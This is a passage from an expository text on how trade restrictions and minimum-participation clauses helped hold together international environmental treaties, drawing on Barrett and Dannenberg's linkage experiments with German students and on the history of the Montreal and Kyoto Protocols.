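Having no treaty is also a stable outcome in both versions. Each of the five players would gain 5 if they all joined together, but a player who joined alone would get 2 instead of 9 in the low-stakes version, and 2 instead of 17 in the high-stakes one. Making more trade depend on membership therefore lowers the tipping point, but it also increases the loss to players who join when too few others do.

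A cautious government that has no idea what the others will do, and so treats each decision as a coin toss, would tend to stay out. On average two of the four others will join, so by joining it would gain two open markets and lose two. The trade effects cancel, leaving only the 3 it gains from free riding if it stays out. This holds whatever the stakes, which is why the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. When the students played, groups that chose linkage without any commitment to contribute often failed to coordinate, especially when the stakes were low.

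The model assumes identical countries, but a real exporter would care far more about losing the American or European market than about losing a dozen small ones. A real treaty's tipping point is therefore better measured by the members' share of an outsider's trade than by their number. Barrett and Dannenberg left open whether the gains from trade are large enough, compared with the gains from free riding, for linkage to work on a problem such as climate change.

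### How much an outsider has to lose

If a treaty requires deeper and more expensive cuts, a country saves more by staying out, so the threatened loss of trade must be larger to outweigh the gain from free riding. Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the greatest gains.

Members could in principle reward participation instead, by lowering the tariffs they charge one another and keeping those on outsiders unchanged. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this less controversial but also weaker. Tariffs were already low when they wrote, so removing the rest would have been worth much less to a country than avoiding a large increase.

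A threat that is large enough to keep countries in a treaty should also be large enough to make them obey it. Barrett argues that a member can gain no more by breaking the rules than it would by behaving like an outsider, so a penalty that deters leaving also deters cheating. This holds only if the trade restrictions also apply to members that break the rules. Otherwise a country could join to keep its trade and then ignore its obligations. The Montreal Protocol's members seem to have understood this. When Russia threatened not to comply, they hinted that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that the threat worked.

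### Would the members carry it out?

Suppose a country refuses to join despite the threat. The members must then decide whether to stop trading with it. If they do, their exporters will lose sales and their importers will lose supplies, and the country might still refuse to join. If the country expects the members to back down at this point, the threat has no effect.

A threat to ban trade usually becomes less credible as the ban becomes more severe. A wider ban does more harm to the outsider, but it usually also does more harm to the members, which makes them less likely to impose it. Outsiders can easily believe a threat to ban a few unimportant goods, but it gives them little reason to join the treaty.

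Barrett and Dannenberg's model avoids much of this problem because a country in it always gains by imposing a tariff, whether or not its partner has one, so the members would want to carry out the threat anyway. This assumption is reasonable for tariffs, which bring in revenue and protect local companies, but less so for a complete ban on goods that the members need to buy or want to sell. A model can therefore show that a threat is severe enough without showing that it is credible. Eichner and Pethig (2015) found cases in which the threat of an embargo would hold a global climate agreement together if countries believed it, but they would have no reason to believe it.

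The costs of a sanction can also divide the members. The Kyoto Protocol let countries buy and sell emission permits, and it let the other parties suspend a country from this trade for missing its target. Barrett explains that they might have held back because a suspension would hurt some of the countries that had kept their promises. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt the members that needed to buy them. Suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt the sellers.

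The offender had to impose Kyoto's other penalty on itself. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that period's limit needed the country's agreement, so the country could demand a higher limit to cancel out the penalty.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) provides a contrasting case. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled that they broke the rules. The European Union could then respond with its own tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin in December 2003, and the European tariffs never took effect. Barrett argues that the threat worked because both sides could believe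 it, since carrying it out would have hurt mainly the United States.

The threat also depends on outsiders accepting that members have some right to make it. Barrett warns that if outsiders regard the treaty as unfair, a broad trade restriction may lead them to retaliate instead of joining. In the linked game, retaliation weakens the threat and raises the tipping point.

### Why Montreal's threat was believable

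Members of the Montreal Protocol had an interest in carrying out their threat to restrict trade even if it persuaded nobody to join, because closing their markets to CFCs from non-members could prevent leakage. Barrett finds this ironic because leakage makes free riding worse but also gives members the motive they need to act against free riders.

The European Community's early support for a total import ban fits this explanation. Because the treaty fixed the date, members did not have to decide again whether to go ahead.

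The export ban was credible for reasons other than leakage. Refusing to sell CFCs to a non-party costs the seller money, but this loss was bearable. The members were going to phase out CFCs anyway, so their companies were giving up sales that had a limited future. Barrett points out that the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements. The treaty created a market for the new chemicals while it closed the market for the old ones.

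The threat also did not have to be especially severe. Giving up CFCs looked expensive in 1987 but turned out to cost little compared with the damage it prevented, mostly deaths from skin cancer. Countries therefore had less to gain from free riding than they would under a treaty to stop burning fossil fuels, so a trade ban on a narrow range of goods was more likely to outweigh that gain. Trade restrictions would be much harder to use in a climate treaty, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and restrictions broad enough to prevent leakage would have to cover most of world trade.

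Montreal's import ban took effect in 1990 against the countries still outside the treaty, so Barrett slightly overstates the case when he writes that its trade restrictions were never imposed because the threat was enough. But by 1997 the bans had almost nothing left to stop, which is close to what his theory predicts.

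## Why do such treaties wait for a minimum number of members?

A trade threat works only when enough countries have joined the treaty, and the first to join cannot be sure others will follow. Many treaties therefore include a minimum-participation clause, which means the treaty binds nobody until a set number or share of states has ratified it. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes these clauses as a response to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

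Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, unless the negotiators agree on a different rule. A minimum-participation clause usually makes it easier for a treaty to take effect, because one reluctant government can no longer hold up the rest.

### The clause in the Montreal Protocol

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Protocol's 1985 framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, also needed enough ratifications to take effect. If governments met these conditions late, the Protocol would take effect 90 days afterwards, but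 they met them in time.

The Montreal Protocol could not start until at least eleven parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. Eleven small countries could have ratified without doing much for the ozone layer, so the consumption requirement made sure that large users of CFCs were among the members. It also meant that countries responsible for more than a third of world consumption could have stopped the treaty from starting by not ratifying. The European Community could ratify as a regional organisation, but its ratification did not count in addition to those of its member states.

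The consumption test also suited the trade measures. A CFC exporter outside the treaty would care less about how many countries had closed their markets than about how much those countries bought. Once countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had joined, most of the world market would close to that exporter. The test was a less exact guide to how a CFC importer would be affected, since that depended on whether its suppliers had joined.

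Governments later set a separate threshold for a trade ban. The Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications to take effect, but its ban on trade with non-parties needed 70.

### What the clause does for an early joiner

Without a minimum-membership clause, the first country to join an ozone treaty would have had to cut its use of CFCs while its competitors carried on as before, and to stop trading the chemicals with almost everyone. The clause lets a country ratify first and wait, because, as Diallo notes, it has no obligations under the treaty until enough others have ratified.

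In the high-stakes version of Barrett and Dannenberg's five-player game, a player who joins alone gets 2, compared with 17 if nobody joins. If the treaty needs three members to take effect, a player who signs first keeps its 17 until two more have signed, so it no longer risks ending up with 2.

Barrett and Dannenberg work out what happens next by reasoning backwards. Once three players are members, a fourth gets 17 by joining and 14 by staying out, and the fifth then gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. The first three can foresee this, so they expect everyone to join if the treaty starts. Each player can therefore gain by signing and, Barrett and Dannenberg argue, cannot lose.

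This argument relies on the last two players acting in their own interest. If both stubbornly or mistakenly refused to join, the three members would get only 12 each, less than the 17 they had before. A threshold of four would protect them better, because four members would still get 17 each if the fifth refused. In the low-stakes version, the threshold is already four, and the members would get 11 each even if the fifth stayed out, compared with 9 without a treaty.

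### Where to set the threshold

If the threshold is below the tipping point, the treaty can start with too few members to attract any more. Suppose the high-stakes treaty needed only two members. Each would get 7. An outsider would get 15 and could expect only 12 by joining, so it would stay out. The two members would also do better by leaving. They would have started a trade war for nothing, and other governments might be less willing to try again.

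A threshold at the tipping point avoids this, and a somewhat higher one gives members a margin of safety. Negotiators need that margin because they cannot calculate the tipping point exactly. To do so, they would have to know how much each outsider saves by free riding and how much it would lose in trade, and governments have reasons to misstate both.

But a threshold that is too high can keep a good treaty from taking effect. In theory, five identical players could require all five to join, since each would prefer a payoff of 22 to one of 17. In practice, some legislatures are slow and some governments want no treaty at all. A government whose ratification is essential can also demand concessions.

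A very high threshold also weakens the trade threat. Members do not restrict trade until the treaty starts, so a government that prefers to free ride loses nothing by delaying. If every country must join before the treaty starts, the restrictions can never put pressure on an outsider, because there will be no outsiders when they take effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg believe the Montreal Protocol's negotiators chose its threshold with the tipping point in mind. This is an interpretation, because Article 16 does not explain either of its numbers. It is plausible because a treaty covering two-thirds of consumption was large enough to make staying out unattractive, but did not require every country that used CFCs to agree.

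### Kyoto's threshold without a trade measure

The Kyoto Protocol had a similar clause that required ratification by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. But the protocol had no trade measure against countries that stayed out. Barrett concludes that the clause did little to change countries' behaviour.

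The United States produced about 36 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. When it announced in 2001 that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the others could still reach the 55 per cent needed for the treaty to take effect, but only if Russia, with about 17 per cent, joined. Russia ratified in 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005. The United States lost nothing by staying out. A higher threshold would not have solved this problem, because a treaty that could not start without the United States would have given it a veto.

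The threshold also gave more bargaining power to the countries whose ratification was still needed. According to Barrett, Canada and Japan worried about losing industry to the United States and would not ratify without generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils. They got it, so participation rose but the treaty achieved less. Russia already had a limit well above its actual emissions, because its economy had shrunk since 1990.

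European governments also made conditional offers outside a treaty, with similar results. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would apply only if the other members of the OECD adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the proposal. Before the Kyoto conference it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if other industrialised countries did the same, and eventually settled for 8 per cent. The conditions protected Europe from having to act alone, but they gave other countries no reason to act.

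In theory, a threshold without a penalty can give some countries a reason to join. In the earlier example of a hundred countries, giving up CFCs costs each country 10 and brings every country a benefit of 1. Suppose a treaty needs 67 members and exactly 67 are ready to sign. Each will get a net benefit of 57, but if any one of them refuses, the treaty fails and they all get nothing, so all 67 have a reason to sign. The other 33 countries get 67 each without giving up CFCs, and the treaty gives them no reason to join.

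The 67 members may also lose their reason to take part once the treaty starts. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to start, so a member can leave without ending the treaty, as Canada did when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012. A trade measure, by contrast, penalises members that leave for as long as the remaining members apply it.

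### Why governments disagree about the threshold

A government that plans to stay out of a treaty still has a reason to support a minimum number of members, because it benefits from the cuts that a larger group makes. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) make this argument in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. In their model, countries first agree on a minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. Some countries join and others do not, and the threshold keeps the members from leaving.

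In the example of ten countries with a shared pollution problem, the treaty without a threshold stopped at three members, and each outsider got 6,200. If the treaty takes effect only with nine members, each of the nine gets 16,600 by joining but only 3,800 if its refusal blocks the treaty. The tenth country gets 32,600 by staying out, so it gains a great deal from a rule that binds the other nine without requiring its own signature.

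A threshold of ten would raise the group's total benefit from 182,000 to 200,000. But the tenth country would get only 20,000, so a country that expects to be the outsider will argue for nine. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find the same conflict when countries differ. Requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power may secure a lower threshold that lets it free ride.

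Climate negotiators' preferences fit this pattern. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2016) analysed a worldwide survey of delegates to climate talks. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred a low emissions threshold, which would let a treaty start without them. These are stated preferences, and delegates may have had other reasons for them, such as wanting an agreement sooner.

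A lower threshold does not necessarily lead to more agreements. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested strict and weak thresholds on groups of four people, who could set up an institution that governed only its members. The groups did not form more institutions when the threshold was weaker, possibly because people hesitate to join when they see that someone else may benefit without contributing.

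Domestic politics is another reason to lower the threshold. Cole, Lake and Zissimos (2026), in *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, model competition between lobby groups that support a treaty and groups that oppose it. The threshold affects how likely one country's ratification is to decide whether the treaty takes effect, and therefore how much lobbyists can gain by fighting over that ratification. They conclude that a treaty with more demanding commitments should have a lower threshold, to offset the stronger resistance it meets at home.

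This conflicts with the advice for a treaty that relies on trade measures. More demanding commitments make free riding more profitable, which raises the tipping point, so the threshold should rise too. A government designing such a treaty might have to choose between a threshold that is easy to reach and one high enough for the trade threat to work. Stronger trade measures could remove the need to choose by lowering the tipping point.

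### Testing thresholds on students

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their theory on 600 undergraduates at two German universities, divided into 120 groups of five that stayed the same throughout. The students played anonymously at computers and could not talk to one another. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. In each round, a student handed in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to keep the money. After each round, the students saw what everyone had done. Each point was worth 4 cents in cash.

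Each session had 25 rounds. In the first five, all groups played a game without linkage, in which free trade was guaranteed and a player always earned 3 points more by free riding than by contributing. Each group then voted four times on whether to link trade to contributing, and after each vote played five rounds under the system it had chosen.

The researchers used three voting rules, each with the low-stakes and the high-stakes payoffs, and assigned 20 groups to each of the six combinations:

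- **One vote:** a single vote for linkage was enough to impose it on the whole group, and everyone could then play either card.
- **Majority:** linkage needed three of the five votes in the high-stakes game or four in the low-stakes game, which matched the tipping points. Everyone could then play either card.
- **Majority with commitment:** linkage needed the same number of votes, but those who had voted for it had to contribute in all five of the following rounds. The others remained free to choose.

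The third rule imitates a treaty with a minimum-participation clause. Students who voted for linkage were like countries that ratify, and they could withdraw only at the next vote. A student who voted against linkage but contributed anyway avoided the tariffs, much as Colombia could trade with the Montreal Protocol's members before it joined.

In the low-stakes game, all 20 groups tried linkage when one vote was enough, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. With four votes and a commitment, three-quarters of the groups tried it, and those groups succeeded. In the high-stakes game, 19 of the 20 groups tried linkage under each of these rules. Fifteen of them coordinated very well when one vote was enough, and almost all did with four votes and a commitment.

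The table compares the groups' choices after the first vote with their choices and results after the last vote. The payoff column shows the average for all groups under each rule, including those that did not use linkage. Groups could earn at most 22 per player per round with high stakes and 14 with low stakes.

| Stakes and voting rule | Groups using linkage after first vote | Groups using linkage after last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups after last vote | Average payoff after last vote |
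|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, one vote | 80% | 80% | 94% | 20.9 |
| High, majority | 35% | 85% | 97% | 20.9 |
| High, majority with commitment | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.5 |
| Low, one vote | 100% | 75% | 72% | 11.8 |
| Low, majority | 25% | 40% | 90% | 11.3 |
| Low, majority with commitment | 40% | 75% | 100% | 13.1 |

The commitment rule clearly did better than the one-vote rule when the stakes were low. When the stakes were high, the two rules produced similar average payoffs. Under the commitment rule, which required a majority, groups took longer to adopt linkage and earned less while they waited. But the quarter of groups with the lowest earnings did significantly better under this rule at both levels of stakes, because their worst outcome was to adopt linkage late or never, rather than to adopt it and fail as under the one-vote rule.

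Groups that failed to coordinate under the one-vote rule usually did not recover. In 15 of 18 such cases, they either kept linkage and failed again or abandoned it. Under the commitment rule, groups that had not yet reached a majority often did so later.

Some groups with the commitment rule rejected linkage, although theory predicts that everyone should vote for it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that some students expected the others to choose their cards more or less at random, with or without linkage. In the high-stakes game, a student who expected two of the other four to contribute would expect to get 21 by free riding without linkage but only 12 by contributing with it. This student overlooks that the linked game cannot start without at least two other committed contributors, and that anyone still outside would then do better by contributing too.

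The students' answers to a questionnaire support this explanation. Those who had never played the linked game under the commitment rule expected others to behave much the same with or without linkage, whereas those who had played it expected a difference. But they answered after the game, so their experience may have shaped their beliefs. Another clue is that students whose group had cooperated poorly in the opening round were more likely to vote for linkage at the first opportunity, presumably because they had less faith in voluntary contributions.

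### Why a vote was not enough

The majority rule without a commitment did no better than the one-vote rule at either level of stakes. Students learned from a majority vote that others supported linkage, but a student could vote for it and then defect by playing a black card. In the low-stakes game, one defection could push a group below the tipping point, because each of the other four then got 11 by contributing but could get 12 by defecting too. Many students seem to have anticipated this, as only 40 per cent of the groups were using linkage at the end.

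The commitment mattered less when the stakes were high. Groups that adopted linkage by majority vote alone contributed at least 97 per cent of the time, almost as often as groups with the commitment. If one member defected, the other four had no reason to follow, because each still got 17 by contributing and would have got only 14 by defecting too. The commitment did statistically significantly better than a bare majority in only one of the four voting phases with high stakes and two with low stakes, and the low-stakes result was weaker for contributions than for payoffs.

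In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, the published version of the study, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. The 2019 version tested three voting rules, but none involved a commitment without a majority, so the results support the need for a commitment more directly than the need for a majority. A treaty can secure this commitment through ratification, which creates a legal duty to act once the treaty starts, whereas a vote at a conference of governments is often not binding.

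In the experiment, though, the software enforced that duty by preventing any student who had voted for linkage from playing a black card. A government can ratify a treaty and then fail to carry it out. The experiment therefore shows the value of a commitment that everyone can rely on, but a real treaty would have to make its commitments reliable by other means.

The students were also identical players with equal votes, whereas real countries differ in size and in what they stand to lose. The students knew every payoff, and the researchers had set the threshold at the right level for them. Treaty negotiators have to estimate where it should be. The experiment also involved no actual trade. Tariffs and retaliation were built into the payoffs, so no student had to decide whether to carry out a threat that might hurt them.

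Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that they assumed free trade would continue if the players rejected linking trade to cooperation. They also left out leakage. They expect leakage would make a small group of countries less willing to cooperate without such a link but more willing to adopt one, as Montreal's members did.

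## Did the trade bans bring countries into the ozone treaty?

The trade bans probably helped to bring countries that exported electronics and refrigerators, especially South Korea, into the Montreal Protocol. But China and India held out for money, and few other developing countries joined before the richer members agreed in 1990 to provide it. The OECD judged it impossible to say how much each inducement contributed, because governments had several reasons to join and many of them grew stronger in the same few years. Barrett and Dannenberg avoided this problem in their experiment, where they could change one rule at a time, but statistical studies of the protocol have only partly overcome it.

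### How membership spread

About thirty governments had ratified the Protocol when it took effect in January 1989. It had 163 parties by 1997, and every UN member state had joined by 2009. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, calculate that industrialised countries took an average of 4.7 years to ratify and developing countries 6.9 years. The average for developing countries therefore falls around 1994, when the bans on trade in CFCs and in listed products were already in force.

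Developing countries took longer to accept the first two amendments, nearly eight years on average for each. Every party had accepted those two by 2012 and the next two by 2014. Many parties had still not accepted the London Amendment in 1997, about four years after the ban on trading its chemicals with them began. Most of them probably used little carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, so they had little trade to lose by delaying.

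### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is the case that supporters of the trade bans cite most often. Its CFC industry was growing. According to the OECD, Korean production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 per cent of the country's consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Losing foreign supplies would then have done it little harm. Early estimates of the cost of giving up the chemicals were also far higher than the financial help Korea could expect.

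Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, while the parties were still considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. The prospect of that ban may have influenced Korea more than any ban the parties actually imposed.

This explanation rests on Korea's commercial interests, but the Korean government had other reasons to join. Public concern about the ozone layer had grown, large multinational companies were already preparing to abandon CFCs, and members could get technical help with substitutes. Joining also required little at first, because developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits. Korea's consumption of CFCs and halons was about 15 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1986. The trade threat therefore only had to outweigh the burden of promising to give up CFCs later,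 rather than the cost of giving them up immediately.

Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and could not become a party, so it had no claim to the treaty's financial help or to the extra ten years. It followed the Protocol's limits anyway and stopped consuming CFCs on the industrialised countries' timetable. Like Korea, it sold large quantities of electronics to countries inside the treaty. Fear of losing those sales is the most obvious explanation for its compliance, although its government may also have wanted to show that it could meet international obligations without UN membership.

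### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

India and China together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people but used few CFCs per person. If hundreds of millions of households there bought refrigerators that ran on CFCs, the added use could cancel out the cuts made elsewhere. Both governments said they would join the treaty only if they received adequate financial help.

At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, financed mostly by industrialised countries. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority in each group, so donors cannot decide alone how to spend the money.

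The parties initially set the Fund's budget for 1991 to 1993 at $160 million and added $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. They agreed on $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Barrett puts total contributions by July 2007 at $2.27 billion. These were modest sums for the work involved. In 1997 the World Bank had $250 million in projects to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals (weighted by the damage they do), or about $5 a kilogram.

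The order of events helps to separate the effect of the Fund from that of the trade bans, though not completely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Parties must ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| June 1990 | The London meeting agrees on the Fund and on an export ban for all parties |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
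| January 1993 | Parties must end exports of CFCs and halons to non-parties |
| May 1993 | Parties must ban imports of listed products from non-parties |

The treaty had included trade rules since 1987, but very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting. Membership rose quickly afterwards. This counts against the idea that the trade bans were enough to bring in developing countries.

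However, the years before 1990 were a weak test of the bans. An import ban hurts countries that sell CFCs, and few developing countries did. The measures that would hurt countries that bought CFCs or sold refrigerators did not begin until 1993. Until the London meeting, the treaty did not require industrialised parties to stop selling CFCs to non-parties, even from 1993. That meeting both created the Fund and strengthened the trade threat, so a country that joined in 1991 or 1992 may have wanted the money, feared the 1993 deadlines, or both.

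The evidence for the Fund is stronger for India and China, because they said in advance what funding they required and joined after receiving an offer. The trade deadlines may still have affected when they joined and how much they could demand. The Fund cannot explain why industrialised countries joined, because they paid for it, and it poorly explains why South Korea joined, because South Korea expected the money to fall well short of its costs.

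Barrett and Dannenberg's low-stakes game shows how money and trade can work together. Free riding was worth 3 points to each player, and the tipping point was 3.5 other members. A payment of 2 points to each member for joining would reduce the value of free riding to 1 point and the tipping point to 2.5. The researchers achieved the same reduction in the tipping point by tripling the value of free trade. Without a link to trade, the payment would have to exceed 3 points to persuade a player to join.

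The OECD describes a similar process, in which the Fund brought in India and China, and their membership made the treaty large enough that practically every other country was then better off joining. Most developing countries that joined later could also apply to the Fund, so their decisions do not show whether the loss of trade alone would have persuaded them to join.

### Extra time for developing countries

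The ten-year delay applied to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. It must have made the treaty easier to accept, but it had been available since 1987. The OECD concludes that the delay was clearly insufficient to attract wide membership, even combined with the trade bans.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the Protocol, identifies the delay as a cause of instability. One danger is that a country might expand its CFC industry during the extra years and then have more to lose when its limits began. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, though from a low level. But of the 60 developing countries with approved plans in 1995, 46 had committed to finishing before the 2010 deadline.

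### Health benefits and substitutes

The treaty might have succeeded without trade bans because the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were so large compared with the costs. The OECD cites research by Dutch and American institutes which estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 if governments did nothing, and double under the original 1987 limits. Under the stricter limits that governments agreed at Copenhagen in 1992, the increase would peak at about 10 per cent around 2060.

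These benefits explain why governments wanted a treaty, but they explain less well why a country that consumed few CFCs and halons would join one. In 1986 the United States consumed 364,000 weighted tonnes of them, and India consumed 2,390. A large American cut would protect Americans even if nobody else acted, while an Indian cut of the same proportion would make almost no difference to Indians, who would benefit from the American cut anyway.

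In some countries, the treaty also served industry's interests. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives to the main CFCs in volume within about five years, given suitable incentives. A treaty would create those incentives by making the old chemicals scarce, and Barrett points out that the existing producers were the best placed to sell the replacements.

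That helps to explain why the United States and other producing countries supported the treaty early on, but not why countries without such companies joined, since they would have to buy the substitutes or the technology from abroad. Developing countries asked for technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the industrialised countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

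Research on substitutes began to grow only after 1987, which casts doubt on the claim in many accounts that substitutes were ready before the negotiations and governments therefore gave up very little. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes, and compared them with those that mentioned other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles on the substitutes appeared before 1987, and the numbers were not rising. Patents then rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent, relative to the comparison chemicals. A different statistical method produced smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

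The rise in patents does not seem to come from companies that had invented substitutes earlier and kept them secret until governments reached agreement. Dugoua reasons that such companies would have rushed to patent their inventions as soon as the treaty was signed, but she found a gradual rise that became statistically significant in 1989. Consumer pressure does not seem to explain the rise either, because patents rose by a similar amount for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances.

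Engineers had known of most of the replacement chemicals for decades, but they still had to learn how toxic the chemicals were, how they behaved in a cooling circuit and how to make existing equipment work with them. Some cuts in the use of the old chemicals were possible at once, for example through recycling, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed new ones.

Cheap substitutes therefore don't explain the original 1987 agreement well, but they better explain the growth in membership during the 1990s. By then, falling costs had made free riding less attractive, though the treaty itself had helped lower those costs. Dugoua thinks the trade restrictions contributed by convincing companies that the agreement was binding, but she cannot separate their effect from that of the limits on production and consumption with her data.

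### What the ratification dates reveal

Economists have also looked for the effect of the trade bans in the pattern of ratifications. If the theory is right, each new member should have made joining more attractive to the countries still outside by closing another market to them. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. The decisions are strategic substitutes if a new member makes others less willing to join, because they can benefit from its cuts without making their own.

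Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, statistically modelled countries' decisions to ratify the Protocol, allowing each country's decision to depend on those of others. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying and found little sign that countries influenced one another. These findings fit poorly with both parts of the usual explanation, that countries were tempted to free ride and that the trade bans stopped them.

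A study of ratification could also miss some free riding, because it would count a country as a cooperator even if that country had raised its CFC output before joining. The Protocol set each industrialised country's CFC limit as a percentage of its 1986 level, so a government that expected a treaty could gain by letting its companies produce more beforehand. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) tried to measure this behaviour in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*.

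Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's entry into the Montreal Protocol brought forward the entry of others (strategic complements) or delayed it (strategic substitutes). In the model, the net benefit of membership grows over time, and each government decides in every period whether to join or wait, taking into account what the others are likely to do. Wagner did the same for European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

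Wagner found that countries' decisions to join the Protocol were strategic complements, meaning that each country's joining increased the incentive for others to join. The title of an earlier presentation of the work, *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing* (2012), indicates this finding. The published article explores where this interaction came from through counterfactual experiments, which change one part of the estimated model and recalculate when countries would have joined. According to Dugoua, Wagner concluded that the trade measures promoted full participation.

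The two studies' results probably differ in large part because they measured different things. Suppose one country ratifies in 1988 and its main trading partner follows in 1992 because of it. A list of members from 1990 shows one country inside and one outside, which looks like evidence against influence. Ratification dates at least preserve the order. A dynamic model can also account for governments that join because they expect others to join later. Because the two forces work in opposite directions, a study that measures only their combined effect at one moment may find almost nothing even if both are strong.

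Wagner's evidence fits the theory of trade bans better, but countries can join in quick succession without influencing one another. News about the ozone hole reached all governments at once, as the 1990 offer of money did most developing countries. A researcher has to separate such common causes from the influence of one country on another, and the result depends on how well the model describes those causes. Countries could also influence one another by means other than trade bans. As more of them gave up CFCs, the market for substitutes grew and their price fell, which also made it easier for the next country to join.

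*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) uses ratification dates for global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In its model, countries differ from one another, can leave a treaty as well as join it, and are uncertain how much they will gain when others ratify. The simulations show that all countries can join a treaty sooner when mechanisms make ratifying more attractive to each country as others ratify. This supports the general logic behind trade bans, but it does not isolate the effect of the ozone treaty's bans.

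### Trade agreements and the later amendments

Lundberg and colleagues asked whether countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. They found 44 such agreements that required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol. The first two, which took effect in 1994, were the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa. The researchers did not study ratification of the original Protocol, because most countries had joined it before these clauses existed.

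The table shows how much a country's chance of ratifying an amendment in a given year rose with each additional trade agreement and each additional clause on ozone. The ranges come from two statistical methods.

| Amendment | Each trade agreement | Each ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

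All the estimates are positive, but the ranges are wide. The results for the ozone clauses are most reliable under the method that allows for permanent differences between countries, but that method cannot rule out changes within a country as the explanation. For example, a new government that favours international cooperation might sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties in the same year, without either causing the other.

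Lundberg and colleagues think countries ratified sooner to protect their gains from freer trade. If so, the findings support the idea that a country with more trade at stake is easier to bring into a treaty. The threat to that trade may have come from a trading partner as well as from the Protocol, and could have covered far more goods than refrigerators and CFCs.

The same researchers found that countries tended to use more CFCs after signing a trade agreement, though on average they stayed within their limits. Ozone clauses in the agreements more than offset this increase. The clauses worked about as well when a trading partner could not enforce them through the agreement's dispute procedure, perhaps because most countries were already complying and had no dispute to fear. The threat of punishment therefore does not seem to fully explain the clauses' effect.

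### A threat that was hardly ever carried out

The parties imposed almost no trade sanctions, but this is not evidence for or against the bans' effectiveness. Whether countries joined because of the threat, for the money, or because CFCs had become easy to replace, there would have been few left to punish. Barrett gives good reasons why countries outside the treaty could believe the threat, but these do not establish that they would have stayed out without it.

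At least one non-party, Colombia, took the bans seriously. It would have had little reason to seek its exemption if it had expected members to keep trading with it.

Better evidence would come from comparing similar countries with different amounts of trade to lose. If the bans mattered, those with more to lose should have joined sooner. South Korea and Taiwan fit this prediction, but two electronics exporters are too few to confirm it. The argument that the bans brought countries into the treaty is strongest for exporters like these, and weakest for poor countries that exported nothing on the list and could expect the Fund to pay their costs.

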